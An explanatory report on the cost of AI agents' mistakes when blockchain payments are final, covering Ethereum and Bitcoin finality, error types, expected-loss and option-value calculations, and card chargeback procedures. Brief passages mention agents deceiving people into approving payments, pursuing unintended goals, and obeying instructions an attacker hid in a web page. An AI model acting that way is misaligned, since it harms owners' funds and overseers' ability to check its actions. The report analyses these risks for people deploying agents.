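# Irreversible blockchain payments and the cost of AI agents' mistakes

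## How a blockchain payment becomes final

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as searching the web, editing files or placing an order. Some agents now hold and spend cryptocurrency, often without a person approving each payment. Cryptocurrency is recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers keep and add to under common rules, with no bank in charge. Once a payment has settled, the sender generally cannot reverse it. Language models still make mistakes, so anyone who gives an agent a wallet needs to know how much worse a mistake is when the payment is final than when it is a card payment, bank transfer or exchange trade, where somebody can reverse at least some errors.

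Finality is the point after which nobody can remove a payment from the record under the system's own rules. The money can still come back after that point, through a second payment in the other direction. The owner usually loses control of the money well before finality, as one mistaken payment of $200 shows.

### From the request to the signature

Suppose an owner tells an agent to pay a designer's $200 invoice in USDC, and the agent takes a different contractor's address from an old message. USDC is a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar. The agent uses USDC on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run as written whenever somebody sends them a valid instruction. One of these contracts holds the USDC balances.

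The model first turns the owner's instruction into a simple call to a wallet tool. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values shape their behaviour, includes a transcript in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looks up a list of known addresses, checks the balance and calls a function with two arguments, an amount of bitcoin and a recipient. In the invoice example, the call would look normal but have the wrong recipient for the right amount.

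Some wallets check each payment before sending it. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes a working system that reduces each request to one wallet, one chain, one address, one token and an amount, shows the result as a preview, and waits for confirmation before using any key. For a while, a bug made the system treat unconfirmed payments as confirmed. Some client software sent the answer "false" as text, and the code treated any non-empty text as true.

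Next, the wallet, which is software that stores private keys (long secret numbers), uses a key to compute a signature over the exact transaction. Anyone can then verify, without learning the key, that its holder produced the signature. Amounts are whole numbers in a token's smallest unit. One USDC is a million units (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*), so the wallet signs a payment of 200 USDC as 200,000,000. The transaction does not include the designer's name. The network's computers check that the signature is valid and that the balance is sufficient. Yin points out that a hundred unintended transfers signed with the correct key are all valid by that standard.

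Many agent payments go through x402, a protocol that revives the web's old "payment required" response code. The seller's server answers a request with a price, a token, a network and an address. The agent signs a matching payment, and a service called a facilitator verifies and submits it. The facilitator checks the payment against the seller's stated terms but doesn't receive the owner's instructions, so, as You and colleagues point out, a seller who quotes the wrong decimals or a look-alike address still gets a verified payment.

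Until the wallet signs, the owner, the agent or the wallet software can stop the payment at no cost.

### From the signature to finality

The signed transaction now waits in a public pool of pending transactions. Each Ethereum account numbers its transactions, and the network accepts only one per number. The owner can now stop the payment only by signing a harmless transaction with the same number and a higher fee, and hoping the network accepts that one first. Ethereum can add a new block of transactions every 12 seconds, and few people read a notification that fast.

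Validators produce the blocks. They lock up ether, Ethereum's own currency, as a stake that they forfeit if they cheat. The validator whose turn it is could leave the payment out, but a later one would normally include it. Finality then takes two rounds of voting, and in each, validators holding at least two thirds of the stake must agree on a checkpoint in the chain. A round lasts 32 slots of 12 seconds. Ben Edgington, who coordinates the effort to speed this up, therefore puts the minimum at 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds, and the average at 960, because a typical payment arrives halfway through a round. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule* gives a range of 13 to 19 minutes in normal conditions. In November 2026, when the wait was still about 16 minutes, *Ethereum's Four-Minute Finality Plan Could Cut Settlement Costs* (Jones, 2026) described a proposal to reduce it to four by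 separating the votes that finalise blocks from the votes that pick the newest one.

During those 16 minutes the record can still change. Edgington writes that the latest 63 to 95 blocks are normally unfinalised, and a network fault or a very powerful group of validators could replace some of them. After finality, no competing history can become final if attackers control less than a third of the stake. Attackers with more than a third could in principle finalise two conflicting histories, but they would forfeit at least a third of all staked ether, almost 13 million ETH.

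None of this gives the owner a cancellation period. If a transaction drops out of the chain by accident, it usually returns to the pending pool and another block includes it. The $200 payment would still have a valid signature, so it would go through again. Recipients are the ones who care about the gap between inclusion and finality, because a payer might cheat them by rewriting the chain. Exchanges therefore wait for a certain number of blocks before they credit a deposit. Circle, the company behind USDC, runs a service that moves the token between blockchains. A standard transfer waits for finality and takes about 15 minutes, while a fast one takes about 20 seconds but has a fee and a cap on the total in transit.

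Others do not wait at all. The Ethereum Foundation describes a rule that can confirm a block in about 13 seconds, provided that messages between validators arrive within eight seconds and at least 75% of the stake is honest. That is still too slow for payments at the point of sale, which need an answer in one to three seconds. *Upgrading Finality 2* (Edgington, 2026) reports this finding from interviews with 19 people and organisations that build on or run Ethereum. So for the owner of a misdirected $200, the relevant time is closer to 12 seconds than to 16 minutes. Faster finality would make almost no difference to this owner, though it would help bridges and exchanges a good deal.

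Bitcoin has no moment of finality in the strict sense. Its blocks come from miners, who compete to solve a computing puzzle, and the network follows the chain with the most work behind it. Satoshi Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that introduced the system, described a record that nobody can change without redoing that work. What grows over time is the amount of work to redo. Let *q* be an attacker's share of the mining power and *p* = 1 − *q* everyone else's. If *q* is below one half, an attacker who is *z* blocks behind ever catches up with probability

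(*q*/*p*)^*z*

which falls exponentially as blocks pile up. For an attacker with a tenth of the power and six blocks to make good, that is about 1 in 530,000. The realistic risk is higher, because an attacker can mine in secret while the recipient is still counting blocks. Nakamoto's full formula allows for this head start, and it gives about 1 in 4,000 for the same attacker and 13% for one with 30% of the power. Bitcoin Optech, which publishes a calculator for these odds, adds a correction for time: if the honest blocks came slowly, the attacker has had longer to work.

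Recipients of large sums customarily wait for six blocks, about an hour. Replacements of even two blocks are rare, but one happened on 23 March 2026, when two blocks from the mining pool Foundry replaced competing blocks from the pools AntPool and ViaBTC. *Two block reorg at height 941880* (b10c, 2026) records the event from a set of monitoring nodes, and another contributor to the same discussion guessed that such events happen about every three years. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miner concentration just exposed a gap in Bitcoin's "six confirmations" rule* linked the episode to the rise of one dominant pool. The formula partly supports that concern, since raising *q* from 10% to 30% alone produces the 13% above. But the concern is for people receiving money, and an agent's owner could not have used the March event to get a payment back.

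### Final settlement and the absence of recourse

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares a blockchain transaction with an ordinary web request and describes the transaction as irreversible, with permanent financial loss as the consequence of error. However, the web request is a weather lookup, and nearly any payment would seem dangerous by comparison.

Large bank transfers are a fairer comparison, and they are also final. Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large transfers between banks, settles each payment immediately and irrevocably. When a bank sends money to the wrong account over such a system, the original payment stays on the books. The sending bank contacts the receiving bank, which returns the money in a new payment if it agrees to or a court orders it.

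So finality by itself does not separate a blockchain from a bank. What a blockchain usually lacks is an institution obliged or able to order the second payment. Validators and miners keep the ledger, but they have no customers in the banking sense and no duty to look into complaints. There may also be nobody to complain about. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list irreversibility as a characteristic feature of cryptocurrencies right next to the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification. For a mistaken payment the missing name may matter as much as the irreversibility. (There are exceptions: some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and communities have now and then agreed to rewrite a ledger.)

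In the invoice example, the money went to a contractor the owner knows, who may well return $200 when asked. A court could also order the contractor to return it. If the agent had copied a stranger's address from a web page, the transaction would have been just as final, but the owner would not have known whom to ask for the money. If the agent had garbled the address into one for which no one holds a key, nobody could have returned it.

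### Kinds of agent error

An agent error, in the sense that matters here, is an action that the agent was able and permitted to take but that its owner did not intend. Payments offer a fairly short list of ways to do this:

- The amount is wrong. Tokens differ in their smallest units (a USDC has 10^6 of them, a token of wrapped ether 10^18), and *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still get the unit conversion wrong. The best-known case is probably Lobstar Wilde, an agent that, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate after a request for about $320.
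- The agent pays twice. In Yin's deployed system, software reported a failure on a swap of 200 USDT, another dollar stablecoin, that had in fact gone through, and a retry repeated it. A swap done twice at least leaves the owner holding the purchased token, which the owner can sell at some cost. An invoice paid twice does not.
- The recipient is wrong, as in the running example.
- The asset or the chain is wrong. Ethereum and its many relatives share one address format, so a payment on the wrong network can go through without complaint and land where the recipient never looks.
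- The agent misreads what the owner wants. Yin's example is "Move my stables somewhere safer", which settles neither which coins to move nor what "safer" means. The right response is a question, but an agent trained to complete tasks has a reason to guess.
- The contract code is faulty. The agent may call the intended program with the intended numbers and get a result that nobody wanted, or it may have written the bug itself.

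Software can prevent some of these faults much better than others. Yin proves that, given honest infrastructure and correct code, seven runtime checks ensure that every fault in the model results in no payment, except the agent choosing the wrong transaction. No program can decide in general whether a transaction matches what a person meant by a sentence. A person looking at a preview often can, and might have spotted the wrong contractor. Nobody checks the preview when the agent runs unattended, and an agent with permission to make transfers can send ten units when told to send one without exceeding that permission.

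The preview, which shows the owner the exact transaction before it happens, also helps to separate errors from bad judgement. If the owner says it isn't what they asked for, the agent has made an error. But if an agent with a mandate to trade buys a token that then loses half its value, the owner might well have approved the purchase at the time. Banks, card networks and exchanges do not refund such losses either, so the losses, however large, are not evidence of the cost of finality.

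Engineers and lawyers mean different things when they call a payment "authorised". On the network, a valid signature is enough. You et al. set a stricter test, under which a signed object respects the owner's mandate only if every transfer it makes possible stays within the approved payee, token, amount and period. In their example, a buyer approves up to $25 for a coffee subscription, to be paid by Friday, and the wallet signs a "permit" that displays the right merchant, sum and date. The permit fails the test because the date only limits when someone may submit it. The spending right it creates has no end date, and in their tests they used such a right to move money to another address 30 days after the buyer's deadline.

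Under payment law, whether a payment is authorised depends on whether the account holder, or someone the holder had empowered, started it. A payment made by a thief with a stolen key is therefore unauthorised, even though its signature is valid. An agent that obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page is a harder case, because the owner empowered the agent but the attacker chose the payment. The $200 payment to the wrong contractor looks easier to classify, but the result is worse for the owner. The owner handed over the wallet and told the agent to pay, so on the ordinary reading the payment was authorised, even though the owner never wanted it.

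## The expected cost of an error with and without a way to reverse it

Finality may lead to new kinds of harm from an agent's mistakes, as well as making existing kinds worse. Marino and Juels (2025) argue for this view in a position paper, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. They start from four properties of blockchains: payments need no approval from a bank or government, nobody can edit the record, accounts carry no names, and smart contracts let strangers do business without trusting each other. Agents make mistakes, sometimes pursue goals their owners did not intend, and can run in large numbers. Marino and Juels hold that this combination creates ways to cause harm that do not exist when agents only have access to ordinary money.

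The argument about mistakes depends on the blockchain's record being permanent. A bank, they write, can often reverse a payment, for instance when the sender got the recipient wrong. But when an agent sends funds to the wrong address on a blockchain, "no entity has the power to undo it", whether the cause was an error, a criminal owner or an agent with bad goals. They also see a danger in smart contracts. An agent that publishes a contract with a bug may leave behind a program that nobody can remove, and that program can go on harming people after the owner has shut the agent down.

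Marino and Juels accept, though, that some existing measures make the harms milder, and several of the defences they propose depend on these measures. Exchanges, where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, can identify customers and hold funds. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens. Ethereum's users have rolled back the ledger at least once, and some contracts contain "escape hatches" that let somebody intervene. Marino and Juels also address two broader objections: that people exaggerate how often agents will err or misbehave, and that these are familiar blockchain harms with a new perpetrator. They reply to the second that agents bring new problems, such as their scale and their tendency to err.

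The paper's concessions about exchanges and freezes seem to matter more for honest mistakes than it allows. It argues that an agent can learn to avoid both, by choosing lax exchanges or using services that hide where money came from. But an agent that has copied the wrong contractor's address isn't trying to avoid them. The recipient might be, although a contractor with a reputation and a business to protect probably isn't. Whether the money can be recovered therefore varies from one payment to the next, so a fraction describes reversibility better than a category such as "irreversible".

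The buggy contract best supports the word "categorically", because a contract that nobody can switch off may lose money for as long as people use it, while a mistaken payment can lose at most the amount sent.

### A formula for the expected loss

Let *p* be the chance that a given payment is an error and *L* the amount. The recovery fraction, *r*, is the average share of a mistaken payment that the sender gets back, counting the cases where nothing returns. Trying to get it back costs *k*, in fees and in somebody's time. The expected loss per payment is then

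*p*[*L*(1 − *r*) + *k*]

Finality affects the expected cost of an error mainly through *r*. It doesn't change the amount, and it changes how often the agent errs only if it makes the owner more careful.

*r* is the chance that the owner notices the mistake in time, multiplied by the chance that some recourse then applies to it and by the average share of the money returned. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank customer notices 90% of mistakes before the deadline, that the bank's rules cover 90% of those, and that a covered claim returns everything. Then *r* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1, or about 0.8. On a blockchain there may be no deadline to miss, but suppose that the owner can identify and persuade only one recipient in ten, and that those who cooperate return half on average because they have spent the rest. Then *r* is 1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05.

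Noticing a mistake in time depends on the owner as much as on the payment system. Someone who pays an invoice by hand has at least looked at it. If an agent pays and its owner reads the statements every three months, the owner might notice only 30% of mistakes in time, and *r* for the same bank drops from about 0.8 to 0.27. Part of the advantage of reversible payments comes from human attention, which people often hope to save by using an agent.

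Now take an invented business whose agent makes 10,000 payments of $200, with an error rate of 0.1%. It should expect ten mistakes, which put $2,000 at risk. Ignore *k* for the moment. With *r* at 0.8 the business loses $400, and with *r* at 0.05 it loses $1,900, or 4.75 times as much. That factor is very sensitive to how good the reversible system really is:

| Recovery fraction in the reversible system | Expected loss there | Expected loss with *r* = 0.05 | Factor |
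|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $100 | $1,900 | 19 |
| 0.8 | $400 | $1,900 | 4.75 |
| 0.5 | $1,000 | $1,900 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | $1,900 | $1,900 | 1 |

The last row matters because some bank payments can't be recovered either. If the bank's rules exclude payments made by the customer's own agent, or if the recipient has emptied the account and disappeared, the owner would lose the money either way, and using a blockchain makes nothing worse. A comparison that assumes the bank would refund the money therefore assumes most of its conclusion, that mistakes cost more on a blockchain.

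The cost of seeking recovery narrows the gap. Suppose pursuing each mistake costs $20. In the reversible system, with *r* at 0.8, the total is now $600. With *r* at 0.05, pursuing a $200 mistake recovers $10 on average, so a sensible owner gives up and loses the full $2,000, about 3.3 times as much. In general, pursuing a mistake makes sense only if *rL* is greater than *k*. With *r* at 0.8 and *k* at $10, the right to a refund is worth nothing to the owner for payments under $12.50.

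The formula works only if *r* is averaged over dollars rather than over cases. Suppose an agent makes nine mistakes of $100, all of which are fully recovered, and one of $9,100, which isn't recovered at all. Averaged over cases, *r* is 0.9. The average mistake is $1,000, so the formula gives an expected loss of $100 per mistake, but the actual average is $910. A per-case average can badly understate the loss if large mistakes are harder to recover than small ones.

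### Repeated mistakes and empty wallets

The ten mistakes in the example are separate accidents, but software often repeats the same mistake. If the agent has saved the wrong address for the designer, every later payment to the designer goes to the wrong place until somebody corrects the address. A 10% chance of 100 repeated mistakes still averages ten mistakes, so the expected loss is the same. But the owner now has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of having $20,000 sent to the wrong place. In that case, the owner loses $4,000 if *r* is 0.8 and $19,000 if it is 0.05.

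Even those two figures are oversimplified, because the recoveries are also linked. If the bank's rules exclude the first payment in the run, they probably exclude the other 99. An honest contractor who has received 100 payments by mistake may return them all.

How long a run of mistakes lasts depends on how soon somebody notices. An agent that sends $200 every minute to a wrong address has sent $12,000 after an hour and $288,000 after a day. When payments can be reversed, a slow owner loses money both through more mistakes and through missed deadlines for reversing them. When payments are final, only the first loss arises, but it is usually the larger of the two.

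Some errors take everything at once. Suppose that on each action there is a 0.01% chance of a mistake that empties the wallet, such as sending the whole balance when the owner meant one payment. Over 10,000 actions, the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A reversible system helps here, though perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose the owner recovers the entire balance with probability 0.8 and otherwise recovers nothing. The chance of losing the wallet for good within 10,000 actions is then 18%, compared with 61% if the probability of recovery is 0.05. Over 100,000 actions, the chances rise to 86% and more than 99.9%, respectively. With enough actions, an unrecoverable loss becomes likely in either system. The amount in the wallet then matters more than the refund rules, which is the main reason to put a spending limit on an agent.

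Expected loss is a reasonable guide for a company with a thousand small wallets, which can treat the occasional emptied wallet as a running cost, but a poor guide for someone who keeps their savings in a single wallet.

### When a human check is worth its cost

An owner who can't get money back can still try to catch mistakes before they happen. Suppose a person looks at each payment before the wallet signs it. The check costs *c* and catches a share *q* of the errors. Leaving *k* aside again, it pays for itself if

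*q* × *p* × *L*(1 − *r*) > *c*

The left side is the loss that the check prevents. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of errors and each check costs 50 cents, or 30 seconds at $60 an hour. For the $200 payments above, with an error rate of 0.1%, a check prevents an expected loss of about 17 cents if *r* is 0.05 and less than 4 cents if it is 0.8. Both amounts are less than the cost of the check, so the owner should let the agent make routine payments of this size without review, even on a blockchain.

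Rearranging the inequality gives the payment amount above which a check is worthwhile, which is about $585 when *r* is 0.05 and about $2,780 when *r* is 0.8. The second threshold is again 4.75 times the first, so smaller payments are worth checking when there is less recourse.

However, a uniform rule wastes most of the reviewer's time because errors are not spread evenly across payments. If the error rate is 2% for payments to an address the agent has never used, the threshold for reviewing them falls to about $29 with *r* at 0.05. The $200 invoice sent to the wrong contractor is worth reviewing the first time the agent uses that address, but probably not the twentieth time.

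The share of errors caught, *q*, is the least reliable number in this calculation. People who approve hundreds of correct payments in a row stop reading them, so *q* can fall as the number of checks rises, and a constant *q* doesn't account for this. If *q* falls from 90% to 30%, the $585 threshold rises to about $1,750. Marino and Juels propose human approval for unusual transactions, but they also want research into how agents might deceive people into approving without looking.

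The formula also assumes that the check comes before the payment. If the payment is reversible, the check can come afterwards, and a later check is often better. The clearest sign that the $200 went to the wrong contractor is a message from the designer two weeks later asking where the money is. The owner may still be able to reverse a bank or card payment at that point. If the payment was final, the message comes too late to recover the money, although it can prevent the next mistake.

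### The value of waiting

In the 1970s, environmental economists studied this problem through the decision of whether to build on a piece of land. Nobody can undo the building, and nobody yet knows how valuable the untouched land will be. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for postponing. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) reached a similar result with the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average, as cost-benefit studies commonly did, will make too many irreversible decisions, even if they don't mind risk.

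The argument also applies to an agent's payment. In an invented example, an agent can buy a dataset for $200 that is worth $230 to the agent's owner. There is a 90% chance that the payment address belongs to the seller. If it doesn't, the owner gets no data and can't recover the $200, because the payment is final.

Paying today gives an expected gain of 0.9 × $30 − 0.1 × $200 = $7, so an agent that pays whenever the expected gain is positive would pay. But suppose the seller will confirm the address by tomorrow, when the data will be slightly stale and worth $225. If the agent waits and pays only a confirmed address, the expected gain is 0.9 × $25 = $22.50, which is $15.50 more than paying today.

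Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the general form. Let *A* be the value of acting in the second period, *B* the value of not acting, and E the average over everything the decision-maker might learn. The option value is

E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

The first term is the owner's expected payoff from learning the facts before choosing. The second is the expected payoff from choosing on averages alone. In the example, the first term is $22.50. The second is $2.50, because paying tomorrow without the confirmation would bring 0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $200. The option value is the difference, $20. Subtracting the average delay cost of $4.50 leaves the $15.50. Option value is never negative, because the owner can always ignore what they learn, and it doesn't depend on the owner being risk-averse.

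If the owner can recover 80% of a mistaken payment on average, paying today is worth 0.9 × $30 − 0.1 × $200 × 0.2 = $23, slightly more than waiting, so the agent should now pay at once instead of waiting and sort out any mistake later. The two choices break even at an *r* of 0.775. Records of losses therefore omit part of the cost of finality. A careful owner who uses a final payment system makes fewer mistaken payments but gives up $5 on some good ones by waiting for confirmations that a bank customer could do without.

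The result has several limits that matter for payments. One is that waiting helps only if new information arrives. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that there is nothing to gain from delay if it cannot resolve the ignorance. If an agent pauses for an hour before each payment, but nobody reviews the payment and no new information is on its way, the pause only delays the payment.

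Sometimes acting is the only way to learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives over time whatever the decision-maker does. But an owner who wants to know whether an address works may have to send something to it. The usual solution is a test payment of $1, which is as irreversible as a payment of $200, but the owner loses much less if it goes wrong.

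Delay can also do permanent damage. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, waiting for better science avoids spending that a government could not recover, but it allows warming that the government could not reverse. An agent that manages a loan backed by cryptocurrency can face the same tradeoff. If the collateral falls in value, the lending contract may sell it within minutes, so an agent that stops to ask its owner could lose more than one that acts when it is only 90% sure.

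Economists also dispute how widely the result holds. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, describe it as established for all-or-nothing choices, even when waiting has a cost. For choices of degree, earlier papers found conditions under which expecting to learn more leads to a larger commitment now. Narain and her co-authors argue that these exceptions are few and probably unimportant in practice. Whether to send a payment is an all-or-nothing choice, so the established result covers it, but how much money to load into an agent's wallet is a choice of degree, so the exceptions could apply.

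None of this shows how large the option value is in real cases. The OECD chapter reports few attempts to measure it, and in a study of forests in Costa Rica it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The same may well be true for agents. An owner who doesn't know whether the error rate is 0.01% or 1% is uncertain about the expected loss by a factor of 100, and refining the waiting rule doesn't make up for that.

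### Who bears the loss

Everything so far counts only the owner's money. When a payment is reversed, somebody else usually has less. A chargeback, which is a card payment returned to the buyer through the card network after a dispute, usually comes out of the merchant's pocket. Suppose an agent orders goods for $200 that are useless to its owner and cost the merchant $150 to supply, and that nobody can resell them. The table compares this with two other mistakes, leaving out the cost of handling disputes:

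| What happens to the $200 | Owner | Other party | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goods, no refund | −$200 | +$50 | −$150 |
| Wrong goods, chargeback | $0 | −$150 | −$150 |
| A stranger receives it and keeps it | −$200 | +$200 | $0 |
| It goes to an address for which no one holds a key | −$200 | $0 | −$200 |

The chargeback saves the owner $200 at the merchant's expense, so it doesn't reduce their combined loss. The cost of handling the dispute makes that loss larger than it would be without the chargeback. A refund reduces the total loss only if it also prevents waste, for example because the merchant learns of the mistake in time to keep the goods in stock.

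The opposite case is the stranger's windfall, where the owner loses the full amount but the money still exists and the stranger can spend it. Many people would still call this a bad outcome, and the law tends to treat it as one. Gillette and Walt (2008), in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, note that in the United States a bank that has paid the wrong person can typically recover the money from whoever was unjustly enriched. A recipient may resist the claim if they took the money in good faith and gave something of value for it, or changed position in reliance on it. That rule concerns fairness between two people, but letting strangers keep misdirected payments also harms everyone indirectly, because some of them will put effort into attracting more, for instance by creating addresses that resemble well-known ones.

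Tokens sent to an unusable address benefit no recipient, so preventing this kind of mistake is worth as much to society as to the owner. (With a dollar stablecoin, the issuer arguably gains, because the $200 that backs the lost tokens stays in its reserve.)

The factor of 4.75 measures how much worse off an owner is when payments are final, not how much more a final payment system wastes. Refund rules largely decide who pays for a mistake, and Gillette and Walt argue that the loss should generally fall on whoever can best avoid it. The merchant is hardly in the best position to do so when an agent picks the wrong product from an accurate page.

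### The case for final payments

Finality has advantages, and Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, described some of them at the start of the 2008 paper. Nakamoto complained that online payments could not be truly irreversible because financial institutions cannot avoid mediating disputes. Mediation raises the cost of every transaction and sets a practical minimum on its size, which rules out small casual payments. Sellers of services that they cannot take back, such as a haircut or an hour of computing, have no equally irrevocable way to be paid. Because a customer might reverse a payment later, merchants also have to be wary and ask for more information than they would otherwise need. Nakamoto proposed protecting sellers by making payments impractical to reverse, and protecting buyers through escrow, where a third party or a program holds the money until the buyer has what was promised.

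Banks also offer this kind of certainty. Gillette and Walt describe how a seller who worries that the buyer will have second thoughts can insist on a cashier's check, which the buyer cannot stop, while a buyer who wants time to inspect the goods will prefer an ordinary check. They conclude that people are better off with a choice of systems that have different rules than with one rule for all systems. Kahn and Roberds (2002) call finality the essential service that a payment system provides. When A owes B and B owes C, a final payment settles a debt and leaves fewer places where a default can spread along the chain. They treat the degree of finality as a choice that trades these benefits against the cost of mistaken and fraudulent transfers.

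The invented business gives a rough estimate of when that trade is worthwhile. Reversible payments saved it $1,500 over 10,000 payments, which is 15 cents each, or 0.075% of the amount. If sellers took more than 15 cents off a $200 purchase for a payment that nobody could dispute, the owner would save money by accepting finality, even after the extra losses. At an error rate of 1%, the break-even discount is $1.50. Final payments therefore suit only agents that rarely err, even though the factor of 4.75 is the same for unreliable ones.

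Nakamoto's argument is strongest for tiny payments between machines. If an agent pays one cent for each of 10,000 requests to a data service and gets 0.1% of them wrong, it spends $100 and misdirects ten cents. A perfect refund system could save the owner only those ten cents, and a single dispute would cost more than that if a person spent even a minute on it. The greater risk is a loop that sends the same payment a million times. A limit on total spending protects against that better than a right to dispute each payment.

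Finality may also make people more careful. Mengle (1988), in *Legal and Regulatory Reform in Electronic Payments*, examined this idea for large transfers between banks, where a bank might fail to settle its debts at the end of the day. Rules about when a payment becomes irrevocable determine who bears the loss if that happens, and those who expect to bear it have a reason to limit their exposure. To bring the expected loss down from $1,900 to the $400 of the reversible system, the owner in the example would have to cut the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.02%, and whatever the owner spends on doing so must be subtracted from the gain.

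Mengle adds that such rules work only if the parties know the risks they face and bear the losses. Owners of agents certainly bear the losses, but few of them can know the error rate of an agent that has made only 50 payments, and the rate may change when the developer updates the language model.

Refunds can also make people less careful, and some buyers dispute payments that were correct. Gillette and Walt argue that when banks must reimburse careless customers, they will try to recover the cost through higher fees, so careful customers subsidise careless ones. But they also see a reason to place some losses on the provider. American banks are generally liable for checks with a forged customer signature, which presumably led them to develop "positive pay", a service that checks each arriving check against a list of those the customer has authorised. Individual customers would have found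 it hard to organise anything similar. An agent's owner can read previews and keep the balance low, but the wallet's maker can build a better preview, and the model's developer can train the agent to ask rather than guess. If the payment is final and the owner bears the whole loss, neither company loses money when the agent pays the wrong contractor.

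## How card networks, banks and exchanges take back mistakes

The earlier example assumed, for illustration, that the bank refunded 90% of the mistakes its customers reported in time. In practice, a payer's chances of a refund depend on the payment system, what went wrong and how many days have passed. A buyer has a strong claim to a refund if a shop charged them twice, but a customer who told a bank to send $200 to the wrong contractor can usually only ask for it back.

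How easily a payment can be reversed depends largely on who starts it. Card payments and direct debits are pull payments, meaning the seller collects the money. If the buyer objects, the seller's side has to show that it was entitled to collect. A bank transfer is a push payment, in which the bank carries out its own customer's instruction and the recipient may have done nothing. Most blockchain payments are also push payments, unlike the card payments most people have in mind when they think of reversible payments.

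### A card dispute, step by step

Suppose a shop charges $200 to a credit card for a chair that never arrives. Besides the buyer and the shop, the dispute involves the bank that issued the card (the issuer), the shop's bank (the acquirer) and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard.

The buyer starts by complaining to the issuer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* sets out the US federal deadlines for this stage. The issuer must receive a written complaint within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. The buyer doesn't have to contact the shop first. The issuer must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and settle it within two full billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then, the buyer doesn't have to pay the disputed $200, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report the buyer as delinquent for not paying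 it. The issuer may credit the account provisionally but doesn't have to, since a credit-card customer often hasn't paid the bill yet.

With a debit card, the money has already left the account, so provisional credit matters more. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers by consumers, a bank that needs more than ten business days to investigate must generally credit the account in the meantime. According to *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*, a Consumer Compliance Outlook guide for banks, the bank has three business days after finishing its investigation to tell the customer that the credit is final or explain in writing why it found no error. If it found no error, it may take the credit back.

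The issuer must now decide whether to try to recover the money from the shop's side. Only an issuer can start a chargeback, according to Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023). Mastercard's *Dispute Resolution Cycle* describes a newer stage before the chargeback goes ahead, in which the network usually puts it on hold for a while and alerts the acquirer, which can ask the shop to settle. If that doesn't resolve the dispute, the chargeback proceeds and the network moves $200 from the acquirer to the issuer.

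At this point nobody has judged the case. The acquirer can accept the chargeback and bear the loss, or reject it and send supporting documents, such as a delivery record with the buyer's address. If it rejects the chargeback, the network moves the $200 back to the acquirer. The issuer can then give up or ask Mastercard to rule, in some cases after a further exchange of letters called pre-arbitration. Mastercard reviews the documents and checks whether each bank followed the procedure. Its ruling can add filing fees and penalties to the $200, and the losing bank has 45 days to appeal.

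In a Mastercard dispute, an acquirer that ignores a pre-arbitration case for 30 days becomes liable for the transaction. But if it ignores an arbitration case for ten days, the system treats its silence as a rejection, and Mastercard decides the case on the merits.

Visa's procedure is similar, but it varies with the type of dispute. In its April 2024 rules, Visa (2024) gives the acquirer 30 days to answer a claim about undelivered goods or a processing error. The issuer then has 30 days to escalate, the acquirer has another 30 to reply, and the issuer has 10 to file for arbitration. An issuer can open a dispute over an incorrect amount up to 120 days after the network processed the payment, so if both sides use all their time, 220 days pass before Visa starts to consider the case. When the cardholder alleges fraud, the process has one fewer round, and the acquirer has to file for arbitration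 if it wants the money back. The side that has to file is at a disadvantage, because a bank will often write off a small sum rather than argue over it.

The networks deal only with banks, so they formally rule against either the issuer or the acquirer. An acquirer that loses normally passes the loss on to the shop under their contract, but bears it if the shop has gone out of business. An issuer that loses can normally charge the buyer again if federal law allows it.

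That last condition can protect a buyer who turns out to be wrong. Under the CFPB's rule, the issuer has a few months to resolve a billing error. After that, it may not take back a credit it has given for the error, even if it later finds good evidence against the buyer, unless the shop has also refunded the same amount. An issuer that misses its deadlines generally has to credit the buyer too.

The cost of these procedures corresponds to the *k* in the earlier formula, although banks and merchants bear most of it here. Mastercard's *What’s the true cost of a chargeback in 2025?* reports that a bank spends between $9.08 and $10.32 to process each dispute and estimates 261 million chargebacks for 2025, which comes to about $2.4 to $2.7 billion. (Mastercard writes "trillions", evidently by mistake.) A bank would therefore spend more on processing a dispute over an $8 charge than on refunding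 the customer, and the CFPB lets issuers correct an error without investigating it. AI tools that Visa announced in 2026 may lower the cost by summarising merchants' documents for the bank staff who review disputes.

### What a cardholder can dispute

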